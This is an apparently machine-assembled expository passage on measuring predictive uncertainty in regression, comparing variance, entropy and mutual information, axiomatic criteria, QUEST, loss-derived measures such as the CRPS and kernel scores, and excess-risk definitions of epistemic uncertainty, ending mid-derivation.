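Differential entropy can be negative. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of about −0.88 nats, and the entropy falls without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, so adding a constant can't guarantee a nonnegative value. Differential entropy also depends on the units. If the 0.1 is in metres, the same prediction in centimetres has a standard deviation of 10 and an entropy of 3.72 nats. The difference, ln 100, comes entirely from the change of units. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) lists both drawbacks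 and concludes that differential entropy is a relative measure, not an absolute one.

These two objections apply to the total and the aleatoric term but not to mutual information, which is never negative and does not depend on units, because the ln 100 appears in both terms and cancels. A user who wants only an epistemic score can therefore ignore both objections. The independence from units is an advantage for ranking photographs by how unfamiliar they are.

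A more serious drawback, at least for an engineer who has to schedule a replacement, is that mutual information largely ignores how far apart the predictions are. Once two predictions barely overlap, a single outcome is enough to identify the right network, and moving them further apart adds nothing. For M equally weighted networks, mutual information cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 nats for an ensemble of five. In the bearing example with unfamiliar speeds, the five predicted means were 5 weeks apart and the mutual information is at most 0.99 nats. If the means were 50 weeks apart, the epistemic variance would rise from 50 to 5,000, but the mutual information still could not exceed 1.61 nats.

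Averaging entropies also changes the aleatoric term. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on the logarithm of its variance, so the average entropy depends on the geometric mean of the predicted variances, whereas the variance decomposition uses the arithmetic mean. For variances of 1 and 9, the geometric mean is 3 and the arithmetic mean is 5. One network with a predicted variance close to zero can greatly lower the geometric mean. If four networks predict a variance of 1 and a fifth predicts one millionth, the arithmetic mean is 0.8, but the geometric mean is about 0.06. The average entropy is then 1.4 nats lower than if all five had predicted 1.

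### Six axioms for a measure of uncertainty

Since each measure fails on some example, one might try to choose among them by listing the properties any reasonable measure should have. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, credit Wimmer and colleagues with starting this approach for classification in 2023. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), also about classification, added two axioms to the list and proposed variance-based measures.

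Bülte and colleagues adapted the list to regression in a 2025 preprint, which assumes that each candidate distribution belongs to an exponential family, such as the Gaussian, Poisson or gamma family. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) then presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The abstract of that version describes a general parametric formulation.

Write Q for the second-order distribution over the parameters θ, P_θ for the prediction with parameters θ, and δ_θ for a second-order distribution that puts all its weight on one θ. TU, AU and EU stand for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The axioms are:

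- **A0.** No uncertainty is negative: TU(Q), AU(Q), EU(Q) ≥ 0.
- **A1.** Epistemic uncertainty is zero exactly when a single candidate has all the weight: EU(Q) = 0 if and only if Q = δ_θ for some θ.
- **A2.** Epistemic uncertainty is lowest for a single candidate and highest for a second-order distribution with infinite variance: EU(δ_θ) ≤ EU(Q) ≤ EU(Q_∞), where Var(Q_∞) = ∞.
- **A3.** For known parameters, aleatoric uncertainty follows the variance of the outcome: if Var(P_θ) ≤ Var(P_θ′), then AU(δ_θ) ≤ AU(δ_θ′).
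- **A4.** Spreading out the parameters without changing their average does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. If Q′ is the distribution of θ + Z, where Z is random with mean zero, then EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q). The strict version requires both to rise.
- **A5.** Moving all the parameters by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged: if Q′ is the distribution of θ + z for a constant z, then EU(Q′) = EU(Q).

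The preprint's results on entropy need some correction because they rest partly on a false equation. It defines total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction, but then equates this with the entropy of a single distribution with averaged parameters. The two are equal in classification, where averaging the class probabilities gives the averaged prediction, but they usually differ in regression. For the three networks, the averaged parameters describe a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, whose entropy is 1.77 nats, while the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.87 nats. The preprint's formula for epistemic uncertainty gives 0.28 nats for this ensemble, which exceeds the maximum of 0.26.

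Most of the verdicts still hold with the correct entropy, but one about A4 does not. Total entropy fails even the weak version of this axiom. Bülte and colleagues argue that spreading out the parameters leaves total entropy unchanged, which would satisfy the weak version, but spreading them out can lower it. For example, if a variance known to be 5 is replaced by equal chances of 1 and 9, the average variance is still 5, but the total entropy falls from 2.22 to 2.15 nats because the mixture has a sharper peak than the original Gaussian.

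Bülte and colleagues' counterexample to the upper bound in A2 compares two second-order distributions over the rate of an exponential distribution, but they calculate both values with the faulty formula. A simpler counterexample shows that their conclusion is right. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the mean is exactly 0 with a probability of 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, the mean is drawn from a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The mutual information is less than 0.07 nats because the rare case contributes little. A mean drawn from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 gives 0.35 nats.

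The results for variance don't depend on the false equation, but the proof for A2 assumes that the infinite variance lies in the parameter that sets the mean. If the mean is known and only the noise variance has infinite spread, the epistemic term is zero and the upper bound fails.

With these corrections, the results for Gaussian predictions are as follows.

| Axiom | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
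| A0 | Meets it | Epistemic term meets it; total and aleatoric fail (−0.88 nats for a standard deviation of 0.1) |
| A1 | Fails: zero for equal means and variances of 1 and 9 | Meets it |
| A2 | Meets it if the mean has infinite spread; fails if only the noise variance does | Meets the lower bound; fails the upper (the 1% case above) |
| A3 | Meets it | Meets it |
| A4 | Meets the weak version; fails the strict (variance of 5 spread into 1 and 9) | Total fails even the weak version (same spread, 2.22 to 2.15 nats) |
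| A5 | Meets it | Fails: adding 100 to variances of 1 and 9 cuts mutual information from 0.19 to 0.0004 nats |

Bülte and colleagues do not prove in general whether mutual information itself meets A4. They conclude that variance meets more of the axioms and is easier to interpret because it is never negative. The corrected results make that comparison slightly more favourable to variance, but the number of axioms a measure meets matters little unless the axioms are convincing.

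### Whether the axioms bind

Some of the axioms look like descriptions of variance. A3 orders distributions by their variance and then requires aleatoric uncertainty to follow the same order, which variance does automatically. A2 likewise treats infinite variance as the greatest possible ignorance. Goring and colleagues object that this ordering "effectively guarantees the conclusion", which seems right for both axioms. In the 1% case above, the mean is known exactly 99 times out of 100, and it is far from obvious why this should count as more ignorance than any Gaussian second-order distribution, however wide.

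A5 is doubtful for a different reason. Shifting every predicted mean by the same amount leaves mutual information unchanged, so in the Gaussian case it fails A5 only when the variances shift. Two networks that predict variances of 1 and 9 disagree about the noise by a factor of nine, but adding 100 to both variances reduces the disagreement to 8%. Epistemic uncertainty should arguably be lower after that shift. Whether mutual information fails A5 also depends on which parameters the network uses. Kendall and Gal's network outputs the logarithm of the variance, and adding a constant to every log variance multiplies all the variances by the same factor, which leaves mutual information unchanged if the means are equal.

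The same issue comes up in classification, where *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* also criticizes entropy for violating a version of A5. If two classifiers assign probabilities of 45% and 55% to a class, the mutual information is 0.005 nats, but if they assign 5% and 15%, it is about 0.015 nats. The gap is ten percentage points in both cases, but the second pair is closer to zero, so one probability is three times the other.

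Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive uncertainty measures from loss functions, with variance coming from squared error and the usual entropy measures from log-loss. They prove that, within this framework, disagreement is unaffected by shifts only if the geometry of the loss is quadratic, as it is for squared error. Accepting A5 for these measures therefore means choosing something very close to variance. They conclude that uncertainty measures follow from choices about the model and the loss, and so need no axioms of their own.

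The strict version of A4 and the full version of A1 are easier to defend because both follow from the idea that any disagreement between candidates is ignorance. They are the two that variance fails, but someone who cares only about predicting the mean can reasonably reject them.

Bülte and colleagues leave open whether any measure meets the whole list. For Gaussian predictions, at least, one does. Keep the average variance as the aleatoric term, and define epistemic uncertainty as

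$$\mathrm{EU}(Q) = \mathrm{Var}_Q(\mu) + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\sigma^2)$$

with the total as the sum of the two terms. Everything is non-negative, and the epistemic term is zero only for a single candidate. It is infinite if either parameter has infinite variance, unaffected by shifts, and higher after any spread as long as it is finite.

The variance of the predicted means plus the variance of the predicted variances satisfies all six axioms, but it is a bad measure of epistemic uncertainty. If y is in metres, the formula adds square metres to metres to the fourth power, so changing the unit can change which of two inputs is rated more uncertain. Suppose two networks predict means of 0 and 4 with equal variances at one input, and variances of 1 and 3 with equal means at another. In metres the epistemic values are 4 and 1, so the first input is rated more uncertain. In centimetres they are 40,000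 and 100 million, so the second is. Checking the axioms can therefore reveal a particular weakness in a measure, but satisfying all six doesn't guarantee that the measure is sensible. Bülte and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of axioms is ambiguous and suggest studying changes of scale in future work. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) instead build measures from kernel scores, a family of loss functions whose kernel controls properties such as sensitivity to the tails.

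### QUEST and the size of the likely region

Goring and colleagues want to replace both variance and entropy. Their measure, QUEST, starts from the highest-density region, the smallest set of outcomes that contains a chosen share 1 − α of the probability. For a Gaussian and a share of 68%, this region is the interval within one standard deviation of the mean, of length 2σ. For two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the region consists of two intervals with a total length of about 4. Moving the peaks to −30 and 30 leaves the total length at about 4 but raises the variance from 10 to 901.

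This measure is motivated by predicting the mode, the single most likely outcome. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the mean of its possible paths runs into the obstacle, so distance from the mean is an odd measure of uncertainty. The length of the region, V_α, measures how concentrated the likely outcomes are, wherever they lie. A user who doesn't want to choose α can integrate V_α over α from 0 to 1.

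QUEST defines the three uncertainties separately. The aleatoric one is V_α of the true outcome distribution. The epistemic one is V_α of the second-order density, so it is a volume in the space of parameters. The total multiplies the aleatoric value by a penalty for error, for example

$$\mathrm{TU} = \frac{V_\alpha(p^*)}{1 - d(p^*_\alpha,\, \hat p_\alpha)}$$

where p* is the true distribution, p̂ is the averaged prediction, and the subscript restricts each of them to its own highest-density region. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1. A perfect prediction leaves the total equal to the aleatoric value, and a prediction with no overlap makes it infinite.

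Goring and colleagues order distributions by what they call levelling, to avoid the circularity they see in A2 and A3. One density is a levelling of another if it results from moving probability from where the density is high to where it is low, without turning the low places into new peaks. This ordering can rank distributions that have no variance. A wide Cauchy distribution, for instance, is a levelling of a narrow one. The ordering leaves some pairs unranked, and it favours QUEST much as the old one favoured variance, since levelling a density can never shorten its highest-density region. They defend the ordering as a more basic notion of spread, because one can restate the underlying equivalence in terms of distance from a uniform distribution.

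Under the modified axioms, QUEST's aleatoric and epistemic measures meet A0 to A5, with the weak version of A4. Its total uncertainty fails A4 altogether. If a model is confident and wrong, spreading out its beliefs can lower the total by bringing the prediction closer to the truth. Goring and colleagues regard this as desirable and reject A4 for total uncertainty. They also want epistemic uncertainty to be purely subjective, so that two equally confident models get the same value even if only one is right.

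The larger difficulty is A1. QUEST meets a weaker version, in which a single candidate must have zero epistemic uncertainty but other second-order distributions may have zero too. Goring and colleagues mention mixtures of point masses as one such case. A deep ensemble is such a mixture, since five networks are five points in the space of parameters and have no volume. Taken literally, QUEST's epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero for every deep ensemble, including the one whose bearing predictions ranged from 110 to 130 weeks. A user would first have to fit a smooth density to the five points, and the result would depend on the amount of smoothing. It would also depend on whether the parameters are variances, standard deviations or logarithms, because each choice gives a different volume.

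The experiments mostly test total uncertainty. Goring and colleagues trained ensembles of ten models, each a mixture of three Gaussians, on 1,000 points from each of three artificial problems with Gaussian, skewed or two-peaked outcomes. They ranked test points by uncertainty and checked whether the points with the lowest uncertainty had the smallest errors in the predicted mode. Over 20 repetitions, the integrated version of QUEST beat variance and entropy on all three problems, while the version with a fixed α beat variance only on the two-peaked one.

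However, these scores used the true outcome distribution, which is never available in practice. When Goring and colleagues replaced it with the prediction of the best-fitting model in the ensemble, the integrated version fell behind on the two single-peaked problems and kept only a slight lead on the two-peaked one. The results give some support to QUEST for predicting modes when outcomes have several peaks, but little reason to adopt its definition of epistemic uncertainty. In a supplementary test that used the epistemic measures to choose training data, QUEST performed about as well as variance and entropy.

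Even for simple distributions, the ranking by uncertainty depends on the measure used. Goring and colleagues compare two beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, one with its probability concentrated near both ends and the other with a broad hump in the middle. The two-ended distribution is much more uncertain by variance (0.125 against 0.05) but slightly less uncertain by integrated volume (0.363 against 0.375). A forecaster judged by squared error should expect a larger error with the two-ended distribution, whereas someone who must name a small set of likely values would do slightly better with it, on average over the sizes of the set.

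## The view that the measure should follow from the loss

Whether the U-shaped beta distribution is more uncertain than the one with a hump in the middle depends on how the forecast will be judged. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that this is why no single measure is best. In their view, a user should first choose the loss that matters for the task, then derive total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from it. They derive the measures for classification, and Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) do the same for regression in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*.

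### Deriving the three measures

Write S(P̂, y) for the loss when the forecast is P̂ and the outcome is y. If outcomes follow a distribution P, the expected loss S(P̂, P) is the average of S(P̂, y) over outcomes drawn from P. Under a proper scoring rule, P itself has the lowest expected loss, so the loss splits into a floor and a non-negative excess:

$$S(\hat P, P) = \underbrace{S(P,P)}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{S(\hat P,P) - S(P,P)}_{d(\hat P, P)}$$

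The minimum expected loss, H(P), is the generalised entropy, which remains even when the forecaster knows P. The divergence, d(P̂, P), is the additional expected loss from forecasting P̂ instead of P.

Nobody knows P, so the next step is to let each candidate P_θ in the second-order distribution play its part and take the average. The forecast is the averaged prediction P̄:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[S(\bar P, P_\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(P_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[d(\bar P, P_\theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

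The total equals H(P̄), because drawing a candidate and then an outcome from it is the same as drawing an outcome from P̄. The epistemic term is the loss a forecaster would expect to avoid by learning which candidate is right before forecasting.

The two rival measures from the last section follow from the same formula with different losses. Squared error depends only on the predicted mean. Its generalised entropy is the variance of P, and its divergence is the squared distance between the two means. Averaging over the candidates gives the standard variance decomposition. For log loss, −ln p̂(y), the generalised entropy is differential entropy and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average is the mutual information.

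The loss can also be a cost in money. In the earlier example, two networks both predict a mean of 0 but disagree about whether the noise variance is 1 or 9, and a part fails if the outcome exceeds 4. Suppose a failure costs 20 times as much as replacing the part in advance. The average failure probability is 4.6%, so leaving the part in place has an expected cost of 0.91 replacements, slightly less than replacing it. An engineer who knew which network was right would leave the part in place if it was the first, at almost no expected cost, and replace it if it was the second, at a cost of 1. These two costs average 0.50, which is the aleatoric term, and the remaining 0.41 is epistemic. Finding out which network is right is therefore worth 41% of the price of a replacement.

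### The continuous ranked probability score

Most users can't put a price on every error. A common general-purpose loss for forecasts of a number is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For every threshold t, a forecast implies a probability F̂(t) that the outcome will be at most t. Once the outcome is in, the right answer is either 1 or 0. The CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all thresholds:

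$$\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat P, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(\hat F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\,dt$$

A forecast that puts all its probability on one value has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so the score has the units of the outcome. For a Gaussian forecast with mean 0 and variance 1, the CRPS is 0.23 if the outcome is 0 and 1.45 if the outcome is 2.

Substituting this loss into the general formula gives

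$$\underbrace{\int \bar F(1-\bar F)\,dt}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\int F_\theta(1-F_\theta)\,dt}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\int \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(F_\theta(t)\big)\,dt}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

At each threshold t, this is the law of total variance applied to the event that y is at most t. The epistemic term measures how much the candidates' probabilities for that event differ, summed over all thresholds.

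Gaussian networks don't require numerical integration. The generalised entropy of the CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws from the distribution, which for a Gaussian is σ/√π. For an ensemble, Fishkov and colleagues therefore obtain

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M\sqrt{\pi}}\sum_{i}\sigma_i, \qquad \text{total} = \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j} A\!\left(\mu_i-\mu_j,\ \sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

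where A(m, s) is the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean m and standard deviation s:

$$A(m,s) = s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-m^2/2s^2} + m\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)-1\right]$$

and Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

The three networks used earlier have means of 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. The aleatoric term is 4/(3√π) = 0.752. The average distance between two draws from the same network is 1.128 for the first and second networks and 2.257 for the third. Between draws from different networks, it is 1.399 for the first and second, 2.454 for the first and third, and 1.960 for the second and third. With each mixed pair counted twice, the nine distances add up to 16.14, and dividing by 18 gives a total of 0.897. The epistemic term is the difference, 0.144, which is 16% of the total, compared with 25% under the variance decomposition.

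Most of the gap between 16% and 25% arises because the CRPS gives less weight to small differences in the mean. If all candidates predict the same noise variance σ² and their means have a small variance V, the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty is V/σ² under squared error but only about V/(2σ²) under the CRPS. If all three networks predicted a noise variance of 2, the epistemic share under the CRPS would be 14%. Their noise predictions in fact differ, which doesn't count as epistemic uncertainty under squared error but raises the CRPS share to 16%. A statement such as "a quarter of the uncertainty is epistemic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the loss.

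The CRPS also does well on the examples that were awkward for variance or for mutual information.

| Predictions | Epistemic variance | Mutual information (nats) | CRPS epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 1, 2, 3; variances 1, 1, 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Means 0, 0; variances 1, 9 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.067 |
| Two peaks at ±3; one Gaussian of the same mean and variance | 0 | 0.13 | 0.024 |
| Means −3, 3; variances 1, 1 | 9 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
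| Means −30, 30; variances 1, 1 | 900 | 0.69 | 14.7 |

The CRPS epistemic term detects disagreement about variances and shapes, which epistemic variance misses. Unlike mutual information, it keeps growing as the predictions move apart. Changing metres to centimetres multiplies all three CRPS terms by 100, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. However, the epistemic term is not very sensitive to disagreement in the tails. The networks with variances of 1 and 9 give failure probabilities that differ by a factor of almost 3,000, but both are small, so their squared difference adds little to the integral. The replacement-cost loss is far more sensitive to this disagreement.

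### Kernel scores

The CRPS belongs to a larger family, the kernel scores. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. In terms of the corresponding dissimilarity ρ, the score is

$$S_\rho(\hat P, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\rho(\hat Y, y) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho(\hat Y, \hat Y')$$

where Ŷ and Ŷ′ are independent draws from the forecast. Setting ρ to the absolute difference gives the CRPS, and setting it to the squared difference gives squared error. For every kernel, the aleatoric term is half the average dissimilarity between two draws from the same candidate, and the total is half the average dissimilarity between two draws from the averaged prediction.

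These formulas need only samples, so they also work for models that generate outcomes without an explicit density. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2024) uses kernel scores to derive a variance and an entropy for such models. Gruber (2024) points out in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* that the expected kernel score differs from the maximum mean discrepancy only by a term that does not depend on the forecast. Statisticians use this distance to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

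Bülte and colleagues prove that properties of the kernel correspond to properties of their kernel-score measures for one or several outputs, such as how the measures respond to unfamiliar inputs. For example, when the predicted means of the paired networks in the table move from ±3 to ±30, the epistemic term grows 100-fold with squared distance and 12-fold with absolute distance. It rises only from 0.1440 to 0.1443 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which treats all distant outcomes as about equally dissimilar.

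A kernel that levels off like this prevents one network's extreme prediction from dominating the measure. But on an unfamiliar input, widely scattered predictions may be the warning a user needs. In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Bülte and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They tested the measures on problems including one-dimensional differential equations, depth estimation and weather prediction, and found that different kernels suit different tasks.

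### Does matching the loss to the task help?

Hofman and colleagues prove that the measure should follow from the loss in selective prediction, where a model may abstain on the inputs where it is least certain and the user measures the average loss on the rest. They average this loss over all possible rates of abstention and show that the best policy is to keep the inputs with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss at an input, taken under the second-order distribution, is the total uncertainty for that loss. Someone whose loss is absolute error should therefore not abstain according to entropy, and nobody should abstain according to the epistemic or aleatoric term alone. The proof is for classification but uses only the expected loss at each input, so the argument carries over to regression. It assumes that the second-order distribution is accurate.

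In their classification experiments, too, abstention with a random forest that predicts forest cover type worked best when the uncertainty measure used the same loss as the evaluation. The effect was strongest for zero-one loss, which counts only wrong labels.

The proof does not cover detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing new training data, so the case for those uses rests on experiments. Hofman and colleagues trained image classifiers on the dataset CIFAR-10 and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher on images from other datasets. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty value than a random familiar one. For deep ensembles and images from CIFAR-100, it was 0.860 with log loss, 0.852 with a version of squared error and 0.762 with zero-one loss. For choosing which images to label, zero-one loss was best, probably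 because only disagreement about the top label can change the classifier's answer. The theory did not predict that log loss would do best at detection, and Hofman and colleagues caution that this result may depend on how the experimenter picks the unfamiliar images.

Fishkov and colleagues provide the corresponding evidence for regression. They trained deep ensembles of mean-variance networks and compared the CRPS, log loss, squared error and the quadratic score, which rewards a high predicted density at the outcome and penalises sharply peaked densities. To test the detection of unfamiliar inputs, they trained the networks to predict a four-digit number from a mosaic of four handwritten digits and took the unfamiliar inputs from other image datasets. The abstention and detection results are averages over datasets, and the last column gives the average rank among all the measures compared.

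| Loss | Abstention, total (lower is better) | Abstention, epistemic | Detection AUROC, total | Detection AUROC, epistemic | Choosing training data, epistemic (average rank, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.318 | 0.339 | 0.794 | 0.825 | 17.2 |
| Log loss | 0.323 | 0.397 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 13.9 |
| Squared error | 0.320 | 0.325 | 0.792 | 0.820 | 17.5 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 | 0.514 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 16.1 |

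The choice of component matters more in these results than the choice of loss. Total uncertainty is best for abstention and epistemic uncertainty is best for detection, as expected. The average aleatoric term does worse than total uncertainty on both tasks, at about 0.356 for abstention and 0.714 for detection, whatever the loss. For total uncertainty, the four losses differ by no more than about one standard deviation. For choosing training data, log loss has the best rank in the table and random selection has an average rank of 20.5, but the standard deviations range from 1.3 to 5.9 ranks.

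The choice of loss makes so little difference to total uncertainty because, for a single Gaussian, the generalised entropy of every one of these losses rises with the standard deviation, so they all rank inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the averaged prediction is not Gaussian. Accordingly, Fishkov and colleagues found very high rank correlations between losses for total and aleatoric uncertainty, and substantial differences only for epistemic uncertainty. A classifier's probabilities can differ in many more ways, which may explain why matching the measure to the loss helps more clearly in classification.

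Fishkov and colleagues' epistemic measure in the table compares two randomly chosen networks, whereas the derivation above compares each network with the average. For squared error and the CRPS, comparing two networks exactly doubles the epistemic term. Under the CRPS, the term for the three networks rises from 0.144 to 0.289. Doubling doesn't change how the epistemic term ranks inputs, but the total becomes the aleatoric term plus twice the epistemic term. With the undoubled total, the abstention score is 0.327 for both losses, slightly worse than in the table.

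### Users without a known loss

If every loss has its own measure of epistemic uncertainty, two papers that use different losses can report different values for identical predictions. A company that sells a depth-estimation model also has no task loss from which to derive a measure, because it doesn't know what its customers will do with the depths.

Alamri and colleagues make a version of this complaint against Fishkov and colleagues, who estimate each kind of risk in several ways and compare all the combinations. Their estimates of the aleatoric part therefore include the full predictive variance, which is total uncertainty in the standard view. The reasoning is that the averaged prediction is the best available guess at the true distribution, so its variance is a guess at the noise. Alamri and colleagues object that a user cannot tell from a list of every combination which one is appropriate.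 They would fix the model and the loss first and accept whatever measures result.

Proponents mainly answer the charge of multiplying definitions by arguing that a choice of loss is unavoidable. Someone who reports the variance decomposition has chosen squared error, whether or not they thought about it. The usual deep ensemble involves two losses, since the networks train on log loss and the user then reports the measures derived from squared error. That combination is reasonable if the harm from an error is proportional to its square, but it still depends on a choice of loss.

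Proponents can also offer default measures. Fishkov and colleagues recommend their total measure for abstention, where it did best with the CRPS, and find epistemic measures generally most suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Alamri and colleagues show that the choice between two losses matters less if they have similar curvature, meaning they penalise small changes in a prediction at similar rates. In classification with a yes-or-no outcome, for example, if all the predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the mutual information is between 2 and 5.6 times their variance.

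These replies are convincing for total uncertainty, where the regression experiments found almost no difference between losses. They are weaker for epistemic uncertainty, where the losses rank inputs differently and a user without a task has no principled way to choose between them. The CRPS is a sensible default because it is sensitive to every kind of disagreement between the networks and has the same units as the target. A supplier who doesn't know the customers' losses can also publish each network's means and variances, so that customers can compute the measure that fits their own loss.

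Another difficulty is that some users know what they want to predict but have no loss for it. Goring and colleagues cite a proof by Heinrich that no loss makes the mode the best prediction for every distribution. A user who wants the mode therefore can't derive a measure from a loss, which Goring and colleagues give as one reason to measure the size of the likely region. In practice, such a user can often state a tolerance. If a robot's path works as long as it is within 10 centimetres of a clear route, the loss can be 1 for missing by more than that and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is then the centre of the most probable 20-centimetre interval, which is close to the mode if the interval is narrow compared with the distribution's peaks.

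### The gap between the model and reality

All the measures so far come from the model's own predictions. Alamri and colleagues take up an argument by Bickford Smith and colleagues that uncertainty alone cannot tell a user whether to trust a model, and they add a third term for the gap between the model and reality. They start from the subjective risk. Ordinary risk draws outcomes from the true distribution and scores the model's forecast. Subjective risk draws outcomes from the model and scores the true distribution p as if it were the forecast. Writing q_θ for one network's prediction, q̄ for the average and B(a, b) for the expected extra loss from forecasting b when outcomes follow a, they prove that

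$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[S(p, q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{expected subjective risk}} = \underbrace{B(\bar q, p)}_{\text{grounding}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[B(q_\theta, \bar q)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

The disagreement is the epistemic term from before, and the average entropy is the aleatoric term. The new term is grounding, which for squared error is the squared distance between the average predicted mean and the true mean.

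For the three networks, the disagreement is 2/3 and the average entropy is 2. If the true mean is 2, the grounding term is zero and the subjective risk is 2.67. If the true mean is 5, the grounding term is 9 and the subjective risk is 11.67. The networks make the same predictions either way, so no calculation on those predictions can distinguish the two cases. A user needs observed outcomes, or knowledge of the true relation, to estimate the grounding term.

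Under squared error, this term is the same whether the outcomes come from the model or from reality. Under log loss it differs, and Alamri and colleagues' choice to take outcomes from the model has a drawback. If the true variance is 1 and the model predicts 9, with the right mean, the grounding term is 2.90 nats, while the corresponding excess in ordinary risk is 0.65. If the true variance is 9 and the model predicts 1, the two values are swapped. Subjective risk therefore penalises a model heavily for allowing outcomes that never happen and lightly for intervals that are too narrow. Alamri and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and see an advantage in penalising implausible predictions, but narrow intervals are the more dangerous error for the engineer with the failing part.

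Their experiments show why uncertainty and grounding need to be read together. They used a binary classification problem with known true probabilities and repeated each run 100 times. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and its predictions were far from the true probabilities. With more data, its grounding term fell while its predictive uncertainty rose to the correct level. Someone looking only at the uncertainty would have concluded that the network was getting worse.

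In a second experiment, Alamri and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 20,000 examples. Networks with only one or two hidden units made predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. A user might well have taken this excess for noise, because more data would not have removed it, but it disappeared in wider networks.

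## The view that epistemic uncertainty is all avoidable error

A wider network would have avoided some of the errors made by Alamri and colleagues' narrow networks, but the narrow networks' predictions gave no sign of this. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes these errors: all the expected loss that a better predictor could avoid, whether it comes from too little data, an unsuitable model or incomplete training.

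### Excess risk

The risk of a predictor at an input x is its expected loss over the outcomes that can occur there. Even the best possible predictor, called the Bayes predictor and written f*, usually has some risk, and Lahlou and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as that minimum. Epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk, which is everything above the minimum:

$$\mathrm{ER}(\hat\mu, x) = R(\hat\mu, x) - R(f^*, x)$$

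For squared error, the best prediction is the true mean f(x), and its risk is the noise variance σ²(x). A prediction μ̂(x) has risk σ²(x) + (μ̂(x) − f(x))², so its excess risk is the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean.

Suppose a type of bearing lasts 120 weeks on average, with a noise variance of 58, and a network predicts 110 weeks. The network's risk is 158, of which 58 is aleatoric and 100, the squared gap between the prediction and the average, is epistemic. The split doesn't depend on the network's confidence. Alamri and colleagues' grounding term is the same squared gap for an ensemble's averaged prediction, but they keep it separate from epistemic uncertainty.

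Lahlou and colleagues illustrate their case by fitting a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a distribution over functions, to points with inputs from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2. In the gap, the model's standard deviation was far too small to cover the true function. When they added five points and refitted the model, the standard deviation fell to almost zero everywhere. Choosing new data by this standard deviation would give no reason to explore the gap, even though the first model was badly wrong there.

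"Epistemic" usually means "reducible with more data", and bias of this kind may not fit that meaning. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), a reinforcement-learning paper about choosing which past experiences to train on again, raises this objection and points out that excess risk has a floor above zero if the model cannot represent the truth. A constant floor doesn't change how inputs rank, but it makes the probabilities more even when inputs are chosen in proportion to uncertainty. If two experiences have reducible uncertainties of 1 and 3, proportional sampling picks the second three times as often. With a bias term of 10 added to both, the ratio is only 13 to 11.

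Lahlou and colleagues reply that new data in a region of high bias may reduce the bias there, because the functions a network can reach in practice depend on early stopping, regularisation and the training data as well as on the architecture. This is reasonable for large networks, but someone who has fitted a straight line to a curve needs a different model rather than more data.

### Where the standard epistemic term leaves out bias

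Excess risk describes one trained predictor. To see where it comes from, imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training on each with many random seeds. Write ŷ for the prediction of one such network at x, and m(x) for the average prediction over all training sets and seeds. The error on a new outcome has three parts:

$$y - \hat y = \big(y - f(x)\big) + \big(f(x) - m(x)\big) + \big(m(x) - \hat y\big)$$

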